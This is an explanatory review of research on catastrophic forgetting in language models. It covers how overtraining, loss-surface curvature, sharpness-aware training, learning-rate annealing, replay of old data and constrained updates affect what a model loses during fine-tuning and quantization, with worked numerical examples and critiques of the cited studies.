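Developers rarely release a language model with the exact weights pretraining produced. Pretraining teaches the model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge collection of text. Developers then fine-tune the model to follow instructions or solve math problems, and often quantize it to save memory. Both steps change the weights and can cause forgetting, the loss of abilities the model had before. Flatness measures how well a model tolerates changes to its weights, so here it is nearly the same as the robustness developers want.

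### When longer pretraining backfires

*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, saved at different points of one pretraining run. More pretraining always improved the model before fine-tuning. But after fine-tuning on a set of conversations, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on following instructions and about 2% lower on science questions than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion. Overall, it did no better than a version with half as much pretraining. Springer and colleagues call this effect catastrophic overtraining.

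The later versions also had a lower learning rate, because pretraining reduces it over time. To remove this confound, Springer and colleagues trained small models of 15 to 90 million weights on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate to zero by the end of every run. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The noise did more harm to models that had been pretrained for longer. In long enough runs, the harm grew faster than the model improved, so further pretraining made the noisy model worse.

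Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate showed the same pattern. Tuning the learning rate for each task sometimes prevented the damage, because models with more pretraining could learn the task in smaller steps. But on four of six tasks, the models' predictions of general web text still got worse once pretraining went on long enough.

A two-layer linear network shows how this can happen. It learns the strongest patterns in its data first. If each layer is a d × d matrix, learning a pattern of strength σ lowers the loss by σ², but noise with standard deviation γ in every weight then adds an expected loss of 2dγ²σ for that pattern. With d = 100 and γ = 0.05, the added loss is 0.5σ. Learning a pattern of strength 1 lowers the loss by 1 and adds 0.5 from noise, so the loss still falls overall. Learning a pattern of strength 0.3 lowers the loss by only 0.09 and adds 0.15, so the loss rises.

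Springer and colleagues did not find catastrophic overtraining in a 7-billion-weight OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is about 430 tokens per weight, compared with 3,000 for the smaller model, so the effect may appear later in larger models.

### Distance and curvature

Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, used the Taylor expansion to explain this fragility. Let H be the Hessian of the pretraining loss and Δ the change that fine-tuning makes to the weights. After long pretraining the gradient is small, so the rise in pretraining loss is approximately

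½ΔᵀHΔ = ½ × ‖Δ‖² × κ,

where ‖Δ‖ is the distance moved and κ is the curvature in the direction of the move. If fine-tuning moves the weights a distance of 2 in a direction with curvature 0.05, the loss rises by about ½ × 4 × 0.05 = 0.1. With a curvature of 0.25, the same move raises it by 0.5. Halving the distance cuts either figure to a quarter.

Lower curvature does not help if it also makes the weights move farther. Suppose a new task requires the two-weight network to output 1.2 for the input x = 1, where the old task required 1. Gradient descent moves the weights by 0.135 from (1, 1), where the curvature is 2, but by only 0.02 from (10, 0.1), where the curvature is about 100. The old loss still rises by 0.02 in both cases, because both networks now output 1.2 on the old task. Flatness can reduce forgetting only if the network can learn the new task while keeping its old outputs.

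Quantization is a simpler case because the number format largely determines how far each weight moves, regardless of curvature. Lower curvature therefore directly reduces the resulting increase in loss.

The approximation fails when the weights move so far that the curvature changes along the way. Watts and colleagues compared its predictions with the actual loss of a 60-million-weight model after fine-tuning on code. Its predictions were accurate for low fine-tuning learning rates and short pretraining, but usually too high for high rates and long pretraining. They were a rough upper limit on the loss in these tests, but this isn't guaranteed in general. A more practical difficulty is that whoever pretrains the model usually doesn't know in which direction later fine-tuning will move the weights.

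### Pretraining for flatness

Watts and colleagues tried three ways to make models flatter during pretraining. They used SAM, raised the peak learning rate (which should limit curvature through the edge of stability), or shortened annealing, the final phase in which the learning rate falls toward zero. They pretrained models of 20, 60 and 150 million weights on 4 to 192 billion tokens, then fine-tuned them on code, instructions, music texts and two sets of math problems. A model that learns more of a new task usually also forgets more, so they compared models that had reached the same loss on the new task.

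The largest reported reduction in forgetting was 80%, in a 60-million-weight model pretrained on 192 billion tokens. Fine-tuning on code raised the model's pretraining loss by 0.5 if it had been pretrained with AdamW and by 0.1 if it had been pretrained with SAM. The benefit was smallest for fine-tuning on instruction data, perhaps because that data most resembles the pretraining text. SAM's advantage grew with the length of pretraining, as expected if SAM counteracts overtraining.

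The SAM models started with a similar or slightly higher pretraining loss, in line with SAM's weak record in language modeling. Watts and colleagues therefore compared models with equal pretraining loss, to check whether the SAM models forgot less only because they learned slowly and had not yet become fragile. SAM still led to less forgetting. On three of the five datasets, the AdamW models became more fragile once their pretraining loss fell to around 3.43, while the SAM models did not, at least within the training lengths tested.

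Raising the peak learning rate also steadily reduced forgetting after fine-tuning on code, even past the rate that gave the lowest pretraining loss. Damage from 4-bit quantization kept falling up to the highest rate tested, which was ten times the best rate for the base model. Annealing over the last 20% of training gave the lowest pretraining loss, but annealing over the last 5% led to the least forgetting. Zhou and colleagues describe a similar trade-off in language-model pretraining, where noisier training tends to find wider basins and less noisy training finds a lower loss.

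Other researchers also point to annealing. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) attributes overtraining to the rise in sharpness as the learning rate decays. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that models perform better after fine-tuning if they were pretrained without the decay.

These results make the 80% figure weaker evidence for SAM in particular. Watts and colleagues chose AdamW's learning rate to minimize pretraining loss, and describe this as an advantage for AdamW. This helps the base model, but their own experiments show that a higher rate would have reduced AdamW's forgetting. SAM's benefit would probably be smaller compared with AdamW at the best rate for later fine-tuning. SAM also used twice as much computation per step, although using the extra computation to train the AdamW models on more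 tokens might have made them even more fragile.

The evidence that flatness itself reduces forgetting is stronger than the evidence that it reduces test error. SAM and higher learning rates both lowered the curvature measured along the path that fine-tuning took. Watts and colleagues conclude that this lower curvature, rather than a shorter path, explains the reduced forgetting. Models with flatter loss surfaces also tolerated random noise and quantization better. When the 60-million-weight model had been trained on 24 billion tokens, 4-bit quantization raised its loss by 0.14 with AdamW training and by 0.08 with SAM training. After the longest runs, the increase with SAM was a half to a third of the increase with AdamW.

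### A test with a billion weights

Using SAM only during annealing, the last 10% of training, kept much of the benefit and added only about 10% to the computation. Watts and colleagues therefore applied SAM in this way to OLMo-2-1B, which had already been trained on 4 trillion tokens. They trained the model on another 50 billion tokens, once with AdamW and once with SAM. Before fine-tuning, the AdamW version averaged 43.2 on ten benchmarks and the SAM version averaged 42.9.

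When both versions were fine-tuned to about the same loss on the new task, the SAM version lost 31% less of its benchmark score after training on one set of math problems (MetaMath), 22% less after another and 35% less after instructions. Watts and colleagues say in one place that it was also more robust after fine-tuning on music texts, but in their conclusion they report no improvement there.

With 4-bit quantization, the SAM version lost 40% less. The table separates GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math problems, from the other nine.

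| Average score | AdamW | SAM | AdamW, 4-bit | SAM, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten benchmarks | 43.2 | 42.9 | 38.9 | 40.6 |
| GSM8K | 44.0 | 42.5 | 21.6 | 35.2 |
| Other nine | 43.1 | 43.0 | 40.8 | 41.2 |

Most of the improvement comes from GSM8K, where quantization halved the AdamW version's score. On the other nine benchmarks, the AdamW version lost 2.3 points and the SAM version ended 1.9 points below the same starting score, so the drop was only 17% smaller with SAM. Math may be unusually sensitive to rounding, since one wrong step can ruin an answer, but a result that depends so heavily on one benchmark needs repeating with other models and training runs.

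Watts and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning, training on human preferences, or adapters (small sets of extra weights added to a model). They describe all their sharpness measures as proxies and call for a better way to predict, before fine-tuning, how robust a model will be.

### Curvature and data mixing at 7 billion weights

Kalra and colleagues measure curvature with critical sharpness, defined as 2/η, where η is the smallest learning rate at which the next step would raise the loss. It can track curvature in larger models because it requires only evaluations of the loss, not the Hessian. To find η, they double or halve a trial rate until they have one rate that raises the loss and one that doesn't, then repeatedly halve the interval between them.

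Critical sharpness in OLMo-2 7B dropped early in pretraining, then rose for the rest of the 4 trillion tokens and the training that followed. This matches the rising fragility of smaller models, although Kalra and colleagues did not test whether the sharper versions forgot more.

They also defined a relative version, which measures how large a step on new data the model can take before its loss on old data rises. If −ηΔ is the step, and g and H are the gradient and Hessian of the old loss, the quadratic approximation gives a relative critical sharpness of

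ΔᵀHΔ / (g·Δ).

The measure can fall without the surface getting any flatter, because its denominator, g·Δ, reflects how much the step also helps with the old data. If ΔᵀHΔ is 4 and g·Δ is 0.5, the measure is 8 and the highest safe learning rate is 0.25. If mixing in old data raises g·Δ to 2 without changing the numerator, the measure falls to 2 and the highest safe rate rises to 1.

Kalra and colleagues used this measure to choose how much pretraining text to include when training OLMo-2 7B on math. When the mix was mostly math, the measure was about ten times higher for the pretraining web text than for other tasks. When the mix was almost all web text, math and general-knowledge questions became the limiting tasks. The curves crossed at about 70% web text, which suggested that this share was a good compromise.

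They then trained the model on a billion tokens of various mixtures. GSM8K scores were best with little web text and a high learning rate, but those settings lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The best balance was about 60% web text, close to the prediction. The prediction is useful because it takes far less computation than training on every mixture. But the result is stronger evidence for choosing the right data than for flattening the model.

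### Random directions and worst-case directions

In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) measured how changing the weights of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters affected their scores on knowledge, math, coding and safety. When the weights moved in a random direction, the scores stayed almost constant up to some distance and then collapsed, so the surface looked like a basin with a flat floor. For Qwen2.5-7B on the safety benchmark, they established with 99% confidence that over 90% of random directions have such a floor at a noise level of 0.01 per weight. Larger models had wider basins.

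In the worst direction found, a very small change to the weights destroyed every ability tested. Fine-tuning directions fell between this and random directions. When the new data resembled the old, the loss surface had much the same shape as in random directions, but it was narrower when the data differed more. Fine-tuning on deliberately harmful data can follow nearly the worst direction, so a wide basin offers little protection against it.

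The flat floor comes partly from how Chen and colleagues measured performance. Their benchmarks count an answer as right or wrong, so the score can stay the same while the model becomes less confident. Measures based on the probabilities the model assigns gave a smooth surface with no flat floor.

This difference may also explain why Chen and colleagues disagree with Springer and colleagues. Chen and colleagues found that basins widen as pretraining continues, and suggest that overtraining could make models more robust. Springer and colleagues found the opposite, but they measured how well the model predicts text. For a developer worried about forgetting, the result from Springer and colleagues carries more weight because they also showed that the sensitive models did worse after actual fine-tuning.

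Chen and colleagues prove that a wide basin limits the harm from any change to the weights, but the guarantee is very weak and applies to a model with random noise added to its weights. For Qwen2.5-7B, they use a noise level of 0.003 per weight, at which the model keeps a safety score of at least 90%. Their formula then guarantees a score above 50% only if fine-tuning moves the weights a total distance of less than about 0.004. The noise moves the 7 billion weights a distance of about 250, and a single step of Adam with a learning rate of 0.00001 can move them about 0.8, or 200 times the guaranteed distance.

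Their training method is more promising. At every step, it adds fresh random noise to the weights and computes the gradient at the noisy weights, so it needs one gradient per step instead of SAM's two. A 127-million-weight model pretrained this way forgot less when fine-tuned on instructions than models pretrained with AdamW or SAM. In image classification, training with random noise had given little of SAM's benefit. The different result makes sense if the goal is robustness to many kinds of weight change, since random noise directly penalizes average curvature.

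### Replaying old data

Developers can also prevent forgetting by showing the model old data while it learns the new task, a method known as replay. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, add a penalty to the fine-tuning loss:

loss on new data + λ × change in predictions on old data.

The penalty is the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and the new ones, weighted by λ. It targets forgetting directly, whereas curvature only predicts how much forgetting a given change to the weights will cause.

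Many developers cannot get a model's original pretraining data, but the model can generate similar text. Marek and colleagues pretrained a 205-million-parameter model on educational web text and fine-tuned it on math. Ordinary fine-tuning caused clear forgetting. Replay, which mixes pretraining text into the fine-tuning data, nearly eliminated the forgetting, and text the model had generated worked about as well as real pretraining text.

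They also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. The KL penalty almost completely prevented forgetting on three benchmarks of science and general knowledge. It worked both with text generated by Llama and with another model's pretraining data. Training Llama to predict that pretraining data without the penalty caused more forgetting than using no replay, probably because Llama then had to learn another kind of text.

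Replay cannot help when a model has no spare capacity. Marek and colleagues trained a model with 6 million weights on 100 billion tokens of text. By earlier estimates, a language model can store 2 to 4 bits per weight, which is at most about 3 megabytes for a model this size. The model could not get better at Spanish without getting worse at English, even with replay. Larger models and models with less pretraining could learn Spanish with much less forgetting.

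Limited capacity is thus a rival explanation for catastrophic overtraining, but only a partial one, because Marek and colleagues also found that models of the same size and pretraining loss forgot less if they had been pretrained with a higher learning rate. The comparison by Watts and colleagues at equal pretraining loss supports the same conclusion. Capacity seems to set a minimum amount of forgetting, and the training method affects how much more occurs.

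Replay also allows faster fine-tuning. A low learning rate reduces forgetting, but training at a tenth of the rate takes about ten times as many steps. With replay, Marek and colleagues could use a high rate and keep forgetting low. Most of their experiments used models with at most 46 million weights, so the Llama result is the main evidence that replay works at a more realistic size.

Other studies support data-based methods. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) found that replay can even help a model learn the new task from fewer examples. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that mixing some of the later training data into pretraining helped the model retain more of what it learned from that data. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) re-examined the overtrained models of Springer and colleagues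 and found that either replay or a gradual switch from the old loss to the new one reduced the damage.

Replay is the better first choice for a developer who controls the fine-tuning. It acts directly on the outputs that should stay the same, and it needs no change to pretraining. Flatness is more useful when someone else will change the model, or when the change is quantization, which usually involves no further training. Replay and flatness could also work together. Watts and colleagues found less forgetting when they combined elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes changes to the weights that matter most for old data, with SAM than with AdamW.

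### Constraining the update

Since forgetting depends on the direction of the weight change as well as its size, developers can also leave the model as it is and control how fine-tuning moves the weights. *CurvDelta* (2026) estimates the curvature of the loss on abilities worth keeping, then restricts fine-tuning to directions where that curvature is low. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) also takes a second-order view of forgetting. It notes that the full Hessian is impractical to compute for large models, and that the usual substitute, the Fisher information, can differ from the Hessian away from a minimum.

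Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, reduced forgetting with a much simpler change. They traced the forgetting to the output weights of tokens that never appear in the fine-tuning data, such as words in another language. Adam rescales gradients, so even a tiny one can produce a full-sized step. Raising a small constant in the rescaling, for the output layer only, shrinks those steps. This removed 39% to 68% of forgetting in seven of eight settings, with models of 160 million to 12 billion weights, without harming learning of the new task. The eighth setting was unstable. The benefit added to that of replay. In the forgetting formula, the change shortens the distance moved. The largest model was 12 times as large as the largest in the SAM experiments.

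Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards for its own answers, seems to cause less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, which trains on fixed example answers. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that, at similar performance on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved old abilities much better. Forgetting depended on how far the model's outputs on the new task had moved from the original model's, measured by KL divergence. Reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the original model because it starts from answers the model already gives.

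Some researchers have added sharpness penalties to reinforcement learning, but with a different goal. Le, Ngo Van and colleagues (2025), in *Sharpness-Guided Group Relative Policy Optimization via Probability Shaping*, give less weight to tokens likely to produce large gradients. This raised a 3-billion-weight model's score on logic puzzles from 0.42 to 0.63. They use the length of the gradient as a proxy for sharpness, but it is zero at every minimum, sharp or flat, so the gain may come from steadier training rather than from a flatter minimum. The experiments measured performance on the kinds of task used in training and didn't test whether a flatter model would retain more of its other abilities.
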